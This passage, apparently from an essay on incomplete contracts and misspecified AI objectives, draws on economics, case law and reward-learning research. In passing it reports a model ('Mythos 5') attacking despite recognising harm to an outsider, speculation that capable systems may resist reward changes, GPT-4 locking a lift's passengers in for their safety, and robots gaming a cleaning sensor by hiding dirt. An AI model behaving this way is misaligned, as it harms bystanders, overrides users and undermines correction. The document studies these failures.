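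An experiment in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) supports that last concession. Buyers and sellers used a procedure of this type. The good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and both sides know which. The buyer announces "high" and pays 35, or announces "low" and pays 10. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a second offer, at 75 after "high" or 25 after "low". A buyer who said "low" about a good worth 70 will want to accept the second offer at 25, which exposes the lie.

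With a good worth 70, the buyer's results are:

| Announcement | Not challenged | Challenged |
|---|---|---|
| "High" (true) | 35 | −25 |
| "Low" (false) | 60 | 20 |

Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and less than 5% of true announcements. At exactly those rates, buyers would earn an average of 32 points by being honest and 24 by lying. Yet buyers with the better good lied more than 30% of the time. The reason may be that a wrongful challenge lowers an honest buyer's payoff by 60 points, as the table shows. A buyer who expects sellers to challenge more than about 18% of true announcements has reason to lie, and Aghion and colleagues found that most buyers, including most of the honest ones, expected to earn more by lying. When the researchers removed the seller's option to challenge "high", lying fell sharply.

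These buyers knew every possible payoff but wrongly predicted how other people would use the procedure, so a contract that avoids describing events can still fail because of a bad forecast. Small doubts about the facts made matters worse. Buyers lied as often when 1% of the information about the good's quality was wrong as when 5% was.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Parties may also leave out a term that they could easily write and enforce. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proved that workers shift effort towards whatever is easy to measure, and worked out how an employer should respond.

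Suppose a teacher spends 10 hours a week on test practice and 10 on creative work. An hour of practice is worth $9 to the school and an hour of creative work $12, but the school can measure only practice. For every $3 the school adds to an hourly bonus for practice, the teacher adds 4 hours of practice and drops 2 hours of creative work. The teacher adds practice until the trouble of the last hour equals the hourly bonus, so the trouble of each extra hour averages half the bonus.

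| Bonus per hour of practice | Practice hours | Creative hours | Value to the school | Cost to the teacher | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $210 | $0 | $210 |
| $3 | 14 | 8 | $222 | $6 | $216 |
| $6 | 18 | 6 | $234 | $24 | $210 |
| $9 | 22 | 4 | $246 | $54 | $192 |

The table leaves out the bonus, which only moves money from the school to the teacher. If practice were the teacher's only task, the school should pay a bonus of $9, the full value of an hour of practice. With both tasks, a $9 bonus is worse than none. The best bonus is $3, the value of an hour of practice minus the value of the half hour of creative work it displaces. If creative work were worth $18 an hour, the best bonus would be zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best bonus is also lower when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, and higher when one task makes the other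 easier.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor, the best contract is always a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The customer wants punctuality but also courtesy and attention to detail, which nobody can measure and without which the job is worthless. Punctuality competes with them for the contractor's time, so any bonus for it, however small, leads the contractor to neglect everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

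The employers in these examples make neither mistake. The school, for instance, knows what it values and correctly predicts what the bonus would do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to a self-driving car. Its designers can reward speed reliably but cooperation with other drivers only unreliably, so they may need to reward speed less than they could.

A fixed salary works for the teacher because teachers do some creative work without being paid extra for it. But if a system has no other incentive, halving its reward leaves its best plan unchanged, so the help desk software would still reduce courtesy to the minimum. A designer has to weaken the measured reward relative to some other influence on the system, as with the car's reward for cooperation.

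### The hired worker and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known comparison is between a human worker and the robot that knocks over a vase because its reward counts only boxes. They imagine a person hired on the same terms, paid for each box carried across the room, with no mention of vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it.

An employer can leave vases out of a worker's contract because the contract has implied terms, obligations that bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. A worker who breaks a vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms supply these penalties, and both sides know about them when they make the agreement. The worker can also trust that nobody will read an unreasonable duty into the contract, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked the door.

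It is less clear whether the worker supplies a missing value or reads the existing terms correctly. One test is what should happen to the pay. If "carrying a box" meant carrying it without breaking anything, a worker who broke a vase should lose the payment for that box. Most people would instead say that the worker has earned the payment but owes the price of the vase, which might be a hundred times as much. That debt depends on what the vase is worth, not on what "carrying a box" means, so a worker who avoids breaking the vase is taking account of a separate value. But a worker who throws a box across the room and asks to be paid for carrying it has misread the term itself.

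The employer made no mistake in either case, because they expected the worker to look after the room and the worker did. If a designer writes the same sparse terms for a robot and expects the same care, they have misjudged coverage, because the robot lacks the norms a person would bring to those terms. A designer who never thought about the room has omitted a value.

To solve this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn in each setting and give such actions a negative weight. They prefer this to programming in a fixed list of norms because the right action changes if the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, and changes again if those people believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods. Language models have made much more progress on the prediction than on the weighting. When asked, Mythos 5 usually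 recognised that its attack would harm an outsider, but it attacked anyway.

### Terms that go without saying

Courts do not add every sensible term that a contract omits. English judges have long used the officious-bystander test, which Lord Justice MacKinnon set out in *Shirlaw v. Southern Foundries* (1939). The judge imagines a bystander suggesting an express term during the negotiations, and implies the term if both parties would have silenced him with an impatient "Oh, of course!"

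In that case, a company had appointed Shirlaw managing director for ten years. Another firm took the company over, changed its constitution to give itself the power to remove directors, and then removed him. The managing director had to be a director, so he lost both positions. The Court of Appeal held that the company had implicitly promised that he would not be removed in this way, and he kept his £12,000 in damages.

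The bystander test closely resembles the drafting test for telling the two failures apart, except that the bystander suggests a remedy as well as a case, and the remedy reveals the property that makes the case bad. Parties would say "of course" both to a term they had taken for granted and to one that reflected a value they had overlooked, so the test does not distinguish between the two failures. The court does not need to distinguish them, because the repair is the same.

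The officious bystander test screens out aims the parties had not settled. If either party would have hesitated or asked for something in return, the court should not fill the gap. Judges can still disagree about what is obvious, and the House of Lords upheld the decision for Shirlaw by only three votes to two.

### A burned music hall and a failed price index

In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), Taylor had agreed to hire the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four days of concerts, at £100 a day. The hall burned down through no one's fault less than a week before the first concert. The agreement had no term about fire. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on advertising and preparations.

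Justice Blackburn ruled that the owners did not have to pay. He found that the parties had made the agreement on the basis that the hall would continue to exist, without such a disaster in mind. He therefore read in a condition that excused both sides if the hall was destroyed without anyone's fault. Lawyers later developed this into the doctrine of frustration, which ends a contract when an unexpected event makes performance impossible or radically different.

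The promise to provide the hall covered a case that neither party meant it to cover, so on that point the contract failed through misjudged coverage. If a bystander had asked the parties whether the owners must provide a hall that no longer existed, they would have answered easily. It is harder to say how they would have answered if asked who should bear the cost of the posters, and they probably had no view. The court in effect decided for them by leaving the loss with Taylor.

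*Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980) concerned a price term the parties had drafted with great care. In 1967 Alcoa agreed to turn Essex's alumina into aluminium for at least 16 years. A formula, which the economist Alan Greenspan helped to design, tied part of the price to a government index of wholesale industrial prices. The index was a proxy for Alcoa's non-labour costs, which it had tracked well in the past. After 1973 the price of electricity, one of Alcoa's largest costs, rose far faster than the index. Alcoa stood to lose more than $75 million over the life of the contract.

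The evidence of misjudged coverage is unusually good here because the parties had tested the index beforehand. Alcoa aimed for a profit of about 4 cents a pound and expected it to vary by at most 3 cents either way. The index's failure is also a case of extremal Goodhart, since the old relationship failed under new conditions without anyone exploiting the index.

Judge Teitelbaum, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, rewrote the price, though he could have released both sides as Blackburn did. Alcoa would receive the higher of the formula price and its own costs plus 1 cent a pound, up to a ceiling already in the contract. If processing a pound cost 30 cents, the formula price was 25 cents and the ceiling was 47 cents, Essex would pay 31 cents.

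Each remedy suited its contract. Once the hall was gone, there was nothing left to perform, so the court only had to limit what the promise covered. Alcoa could still make aluminium and Essex still wanted it, so ending the contract would have destroyed a useful arrangement. But rewriting a term requires more information than cancelling it, and Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. Teitelbaum did have the parties' own forecast, and he set the new minimum profit at the bottom of the range they had expected.

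There is also a case for holding Alcoa to the formula. The contract protected Essex with a ceiling but gave Alcoa no matching floor, so the parties may have decided that Alcoa would carry this risk, which would mean there was no gap to fill. The parties settled while an appeal was pending, and other American courts have rarely followed the decision.

### Default rules

The law has default rules for common gaps, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, so courts do not have to reconstruct each bargain from the beginning. One such rule probably protects the buyer of the peas, because sales law in many countries requires a merchant's goods to be of acceptable quality even if the contract doesn't mention it.

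Lawmakers often choose the default that most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that at least one party would not want. This "penalty default", as they called it, gives that party a reason to raise the matter during negotiations.

Their main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester had stopped because its crankshaft broke, and a carrier was late delivering the broken shaft to the engineers who would make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier could not reasonably have expected such a loss. Under this rule, a miller who wants protection has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost. The carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers always had to pay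 for every loss, millers with a lot at stake could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

A default based on what most people want can repair either failure, because it supplies an answer whether the parties overlooked a value or misjudged what their words covered. A penalty default targets gaps with a different cause, where a party hides what it knows. It works only if that party knows the rule and has thought of the problem, so even a harsh default will not make a miller mention a delay that the miller never considered.

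### Renegotiation and the right to decide

Parties can also leave a question open and settle it when it arises. *More is Less* (2013), a paper by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and the economist Oliver Hart, argues that parties may leave gaps on purpose because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder, according to the summary in Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013).

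Renegotiation gives power to whichever side loses less by waiting. Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody can define "pure" in advance. Ten years later, the problem is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant can ask for better coal, but the mine can charge heavily for the change because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A plant that expects it may build further away, between several mines, and pay more for transport every year.

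The plant's other option is to buy the mine. For Oliver Hart, owning an asset means having the residual control right, the right to decide how to use it wherever the contract leaves that open. As owner, the plant can order the mine's manager to dig coal with less ash. This works whether the plant never thought about ash, wrongly expected the word "pure" to exclude it, or had no view about ash until it saw the effects, so the plant can fix the problem without first working out which failure caused it.

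However, selling the mine to the plant gives the mine's manager less reason to look for improvements. When she owned the mine, she could carry out her own ideas and keep the profits. Now she needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand a share. Oliver Hart concludes that control should depend on whose investment matters more, so in some cases the mine should buy the plant.

The designer of an AI system normally keeps the right to change its reward without giving the system anything in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this may not last, because a sufficiently capable system that does well under its current reward has a reason to resist a new one. Designers might then have to "buy it out", as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms. They call this speculative, but conclude that designers should consider, when they write the first version of a reward,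 how easily they could replace it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask what it would mean to give the machine the control rights. If an agent's decisions affect profits more than its employer's do, the best arrangement may be to sell the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its actions. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depends on the network's size, its advertising revenue and the publicity it receives. They recall that Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all such measures. A reward this broad could penalise an offence its designers had never thought of. It would still not penalise harm to people whose complaints do not affect the business.

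A right to decide is also of little use without information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects a well-informed boss to overrule them has less reason to learn about the job, so a boss can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. People who oversee an AI system would run a serious risk by copying that boss, because they could keep the formal right to overrule the system without knowing when to use it.

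## Repairs for values that were left out

Designers can add a term for an omitted value only after someone notices the omission. Some repairs are meant to help people find signs of missing values, and others to limit the damage from omissions that go unnoticed.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

A person may push a robot's arm during a task for a reason that none of the robot's features capture. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows how a robot can detect this. In the paper, a robot carries a cup and chooses its path by weighing a few features, such as distance from the table. Most learning methods assume that the person wants some weighting of those features, and look for the one that best explains the push. If the person is trying to keep the cup upright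 and the robot has no feature for tilt, these methods change the wrong weight.

Bobu and colleagues add a second number, β, for how well the known features explain what the person did. Designers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot estimates it from each push, by comparing the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

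Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height. One person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, and another with 3 downwards and 4 sideways. In both cases, the gentlest push with the same effect on height is 3 straight down. The squared force exceeds that minimum by 1 for the first person and by 16 for the second, so β is one-sixteenth as large for the second. The robot treats the first push as being about height and adjusts its weight on height, but largely ignores the second push when learning.

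In one experiment, 12 people guided the arm past a laptop to a table. When they protected the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, confidence was low for every possible weighting. In a later study, another 12 people corrected the robot as it moved. When they corrected something outside its features, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired path than one with a fixed β. The two did equally well when the features were adequate. Participants noticed less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β but did not rate it as better at completing the task, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction still doesn't do what the person wanted.

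The method can overlook a missing feature if a known one happens to fit the person's push. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their bodies also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect more of these mistakes as robots' feature sets grow, because some combination of features will fit almost any single push. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because it can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people behave.

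### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects a gap, a person can fill it with "feature traces", the method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network then learns a function that falls along each trace, with similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. Ten traces of 39 positions each are enough to supply 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties. The robot adds the new feature to its list and uses the original correction to work out the feature's weight.

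Using an expert's traces on a real robot arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than learning from whole demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve less experienced users then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than expert-taught ones, but a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

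However, the researchers told these users which feature to teach, so the study shows that people can convey a value they have in mind, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Some values may also be too abstract to show by moving an arm, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method by also letting the person move objects in the scene.

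A robot can also give too little weight to a feature already on its list, because the person was attending to something else while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features by checking how much each one varies between demonstrations. A person who is controlling a feature keeps it fairly constant, so wide variation suggests that the person either doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot names the feature in plain language and asks for more demonstrations with it in mind.

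Twelve people tried this with a physical robot arm. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking for more demonstrations without explanation lowered it by 0.018. Showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016, and they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Much of the benefit came from the extra weight the learning method gave to the named feature. When Merker and colleagues applied this weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

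The robot can only ask about features on its list. In some of the simulations, a language model first removed features that a typical person would not consider necessary, which avoided pointless questions. But this step could also remove values that matter to only a few households, and those are the values a designer is most likely to have left out.

### Language models that ask questions

A language model can ask in words about a gap in its instructions, but only if it notices the gap. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They did 20,160 runs, using five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected the original constraints, including any that had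 been removed from the instructions.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Users usually notice a missing goal because the agent gets stuck, but a missing constraint doesn't change how often the agent finishes, so the completion rate doesn't reveal the problem. Agents also rarely asked about unclear constraints, which is why the estimated gain in the last row is so small.

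The zero is harsh. Some of the missing rules may have been impossible to guess, so even a careful person might have broken them. The estimates in the last column are generous. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so Huang and colleagues assumed that an agent that asked would do as well as it did with complete instructions. But a user who overlooked a constraint may not be able to supply it when asked.

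Models differ greatly in how often they ask questions when a task is incomplete. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of such sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Training can raise the rate. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions.

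*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levels off or falls as a model asks more questions, because some of the answers are irrelevant or unusable. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Learning a value from what people do requires assumptions about how they choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will wrongly infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, so an attempt to discover a missing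 value adds three false ones.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small simulated worlds where a robot learned from a person's choice of path. In one world, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted.

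Not every error of this kind does harm. The median loss was zero in all five types of mismatch tested. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, assuming too many options and assuming too few provably cancel out on average. The worst losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person and each set contained options that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. The problem can arise with any choice that a robot treats as evidence, including a designer's choice of reward function.

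Even with a correct model of how a person's values shape their behaviour, we may not be able to tell what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Someone who always walks round a vase of water may value the vase or may want to keep their feet dry, and these values could lead to different behaviour once the vase is empty. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward is wrong. They do not expect anyone to remove either problem completely, except perhaps in very narrow areas.

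### Penalties for changing things

Unlike the methods so far, an impact penalty doesn't need any sign of the missing value, because it takes points away for any change to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the likely states of the world with those likely if the AI system had never existed, and to penalise large differences. The penalty would give the robot carrying a box a reason to avoid the vase, even though nobody had specified that the vase mattered.

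The difficulty is deciding how large the penalty should be. In the help desk example, the owner forgot courtesy and the software is rewarded for speed and accuracy. The desk starts with 16 of its 24 staff-hours on courtesy and a true utility of 8, out of a possible 9. Suppose the software loses points for every hour it moves away from courtesy, and the lowest possible courtesy score is 0.

| Penalty per hour moved | Hours left on courtesy | True utility |
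|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 7.05 |
| 0.14 | 3.4 | 8.49 |
| 0.18 | 8.0 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 8.70 |
| 0.40 | 16.0 | 8.00 |

The software cuts courtesy to the minimum if the penalty is too small and changes nothing if it is too large. The best penalty, 0.18, equals the value of the last hour of courtesy under the ideal plan, so the owner can't set it correctly without knowing the value of courtesy, which they forgot to include.

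Some tasks require changing almost everything in the environment. A robot that clears out a flooded house has to move nearly everything in it, so a general penalty for making changes that is strong enough to protect one photograph album might stop the robot from working at all. A weaker penalty would let it do the job but might not save the album.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an ideal form of this caution, in which the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the other attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The robot then cannot make things worse, though it may not improve them. At the help desk, courtesy would keep its 16 hours, and the other eight are already divided equally between speed and accuracy, so utility would stay at 8. If the desk had started with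 one hour on courtesy, callers would have kept getting rude service.

It is also unclear how a robot could do this in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from unmentioned attributes only when it uses them to increase the proxy.

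To choose the proxy, the person then works out each attribute's sensitivity, meaning how much utility one more unit of resources would add. The proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps towards such a proxy raise true utility, as long as the robot does not change the world too fast for the person to react. At the help desk, an extra hour adds about 0.36 to utility if spent on speed or accuracy and 0.09 if spent on courtesy, which is why the owner's original proxy helped at first.

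With more attributes, either remedy alone can stop short of the best state, but combining them reaches it. At each step, the person puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed. The help desk would first split 20 hours equally between speed and courtesy while accuracy kept its four. It would then split 14 hours equally between speed and accuracy. After a third split, again between speed and courtesy, utility would be 8.98.

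These proofs assume that the person knows how much every attribute matters, including those missing from the current proxy. The assumption is realistic for a value left out because it was hard to measure or because the proxy had room for only a few terms. But an owner who has forgotten courtesy cannot work out how much it matters. Regularly listening to a few calls may remind the owner of it, though the proofs do not cover this. The person must also remain able to change the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that the robot must not interfere with this.

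### Asking more people

Asking more people may turn up values the author forgot. If one person in a hundred would mention a particular value, a random group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 300 has about a 95% chance. One person's suggestion may also remind others of a value they hold, since participants in the study by Bond and colleagues recognised objectives they had failed to list.

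In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed principles for training a language model and to add their own. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic may have already considered both and given them less space, so the difference does not prove that it had overlooked them.

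Votes are better at measuring support than at finding gaps. A concern that affects few people may be suggested and then lose the vote, in which case the organisers leave it out knowingly. A random sample of one country also excludes everyone who lives elsewhere, and a value that everyone in the group overlooks will stay missing however large the group is.

### Values that have not formed yet

All these methods work best when someone already holds the missing value. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often have no preference to report until they learn more about the options. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples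 and in 75% after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which language models help simulated shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time, and no model exceeded 56%. Each simulated shopper has a target item from the beginning, though, and the conversation only reveals why they would want it. A benchmark like this needs a right answer to score against, so it cannot test what a model should do when no right answer exists yet.

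In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), people rated 169 preferences they had expressed while using software that suggested possible changes. They attributed 63% to seeing a suggestion and said the rest were already on their minds. Some of the 63% may have been values they held but had not thought of, as in the study by Bond and colleagues. Others may have been unsettled aims, which a different suggestion might have settled another way, so those preferences are weak evidence of what the person wanted before seeing the suggestion.

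People may also answer just because someone asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that users sometimes gave answers they didn't feel strongly about, and that a system can then give those answers too much weight. It recommends letting people mark a preference as tentative or say they are not sure, and giving such answers less weight.

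## Repairs for misjudged coverage, and repairs that serve both failures

An author who has misjudged coverage already knows what they want and would reject the bad cases if they saw them. Most repairs for this failure therefore either show the author those cases before the system finds them or stop the system from reaching them.

In adversarial testing, people or programs look for behaviour that scores well but the author would reject. The nurse who rewarded the hospital robot for getting trays through a doorway could have asked a colleague to earn the points without feeding anyone, and the colleague would probably have thought of putting the trays on the floor within minutes. Authors can also write worked examples that show how particular cases should come out. A constraint forbids an action outright, as when the tokamak team took the auxiliary coils away from its controller. In a staged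 release, a developer starts with a few users or limited powers, then adds more after checking the results.

These methods can miss failures. Pan and colleagues found that true reward can drop suddenly once a system reaches a certain size, so a system could pass every early stage of a release and fail at the last. The methods also help less with omitted values, because the author may see a bad case and approve it, as the owner of the bottle factory would have.

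### Looking for rules that models read differently

Written principles are harder to test than a reward function, because somebody has to decide what each principle requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for unclear principles by finding requests that different language models handle differently. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, and had language models write requests in which the values in each pair conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

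This produced more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models answered them, and each answer was then graded from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided whether to flag it as breaking the Spec or as unclear.

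| Source of 1,000 sampled requests | All five answers passed | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests that divided the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In another comparison, the judges flagged all five answers for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for potentially dangerous information that also has legitimate research uses. Refusing breaks the principle of assuming the user's best intentions, and answering breaks the safety principles. The Spec's writers presumably wanted both principles but did not predict that both would apply to the same request, so this is misjudged coverage.

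Other requests exposed missing detail in the Spec. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others only refused, but all the answers complied with the Spec. Its authors may have forgotten to ask for alternatives, or they may have had no view on how much help a refusal should include.

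The method finds passages worth rereading but does not prove them faulty. Five models can also break a clear rule because OpenAI trained them badly. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. One judge accepted a home-school science course that left out evolution because it contained no false statements, while another rejected it for omitting well-established science. Since the requests were designed to set values against each other, the percentages do not show how often ordinary users run into these problems.

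Disagreement between models also can't reveal a rule that they all misread in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the Spec requires models to present any point of view and includes an example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. But a plan to sell a legal product differs a lot from an essay arguing for a false medical claim, so OpenAI might not have expected its example to cover the essay.

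### Borrowing rules of interpretation from the law

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how differently models read the same rule and tries two remedies borrowed from law. It opens with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

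For their main experiments, He and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of written principles used in training. Five open models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations. Without further guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly, although most models read a few rules narrowly.

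He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree. If a share p of the judges say that an answer complies, the entropy in bits is:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

One remedy was to tell every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or following the rule's broader purpose. He and colleagues tried 12 methods on the five rules with the most disagreement. Entropy was highest or nearly highest for all five when judges were given no method. Almost any method helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

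The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or government agency might. Ideally, the new wording minimises the sum of disagreement in the hardest scenario and a penalty for undesirable changes such as extra length. In practice, He and colleagues had a model revise each rule until readings based on the 12 methods agreed more often. They report that both remedies made judgements significantly more consistent.

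Consistent judgements can still be wrong. Five judges might all agree that "No dogs allowed" keeps out guide dogs, which gives an entropy of zero, even if the restaurant's owner never meant to exclude them. Entropy measures only how much the judges disagree, so it can show that a rule's coverage is unclear but not that it is clear and mistaken. To find that kind of mistake, someone has to compare the judgements with what the rule's author wanted.

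He et al. point out that AI constitutions usually lack anything like the committee reports and debates that help courts interpret statutes. An author who scores sample cases in advance to help diagnose failures could also keep them to fill this gap.

### A repair in a world with a known gap

Testing a repair properly requires knowing every way the specification is wrong, so Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built the fault in deliberately. A simulated robot works on a grid of 25 squares, with dirt on four and a bin on another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so the robot also earns reward for hiding dirt or for picking it up and never delivering it. The true reward counts only deliveries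 to the bin.

Osei trained one robot on the sensor alone. In training, the other lost 2 points for each rug it used and 2 points if it was still holding dirt at the end.

| Final result | Sensor reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |

The sensor score was the same before and after the repair, so a designer watching only that score would have missed the improvement.

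Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under a rug or into the robot's container, so the gain in the sensor score exceeds deliveries by exactly the number of penalised acts. If a designer limits the robot to K penalised acts, deliveries can therefore fall short of that gain by at most K.

The equation also shows that the repair was incomplete. The second robot's sensor score rose by 3 with only two deliveries and no rugs, so the robot must have been holding the third unit when time ran out. But Osei writes that the final robot was free of both exploits.

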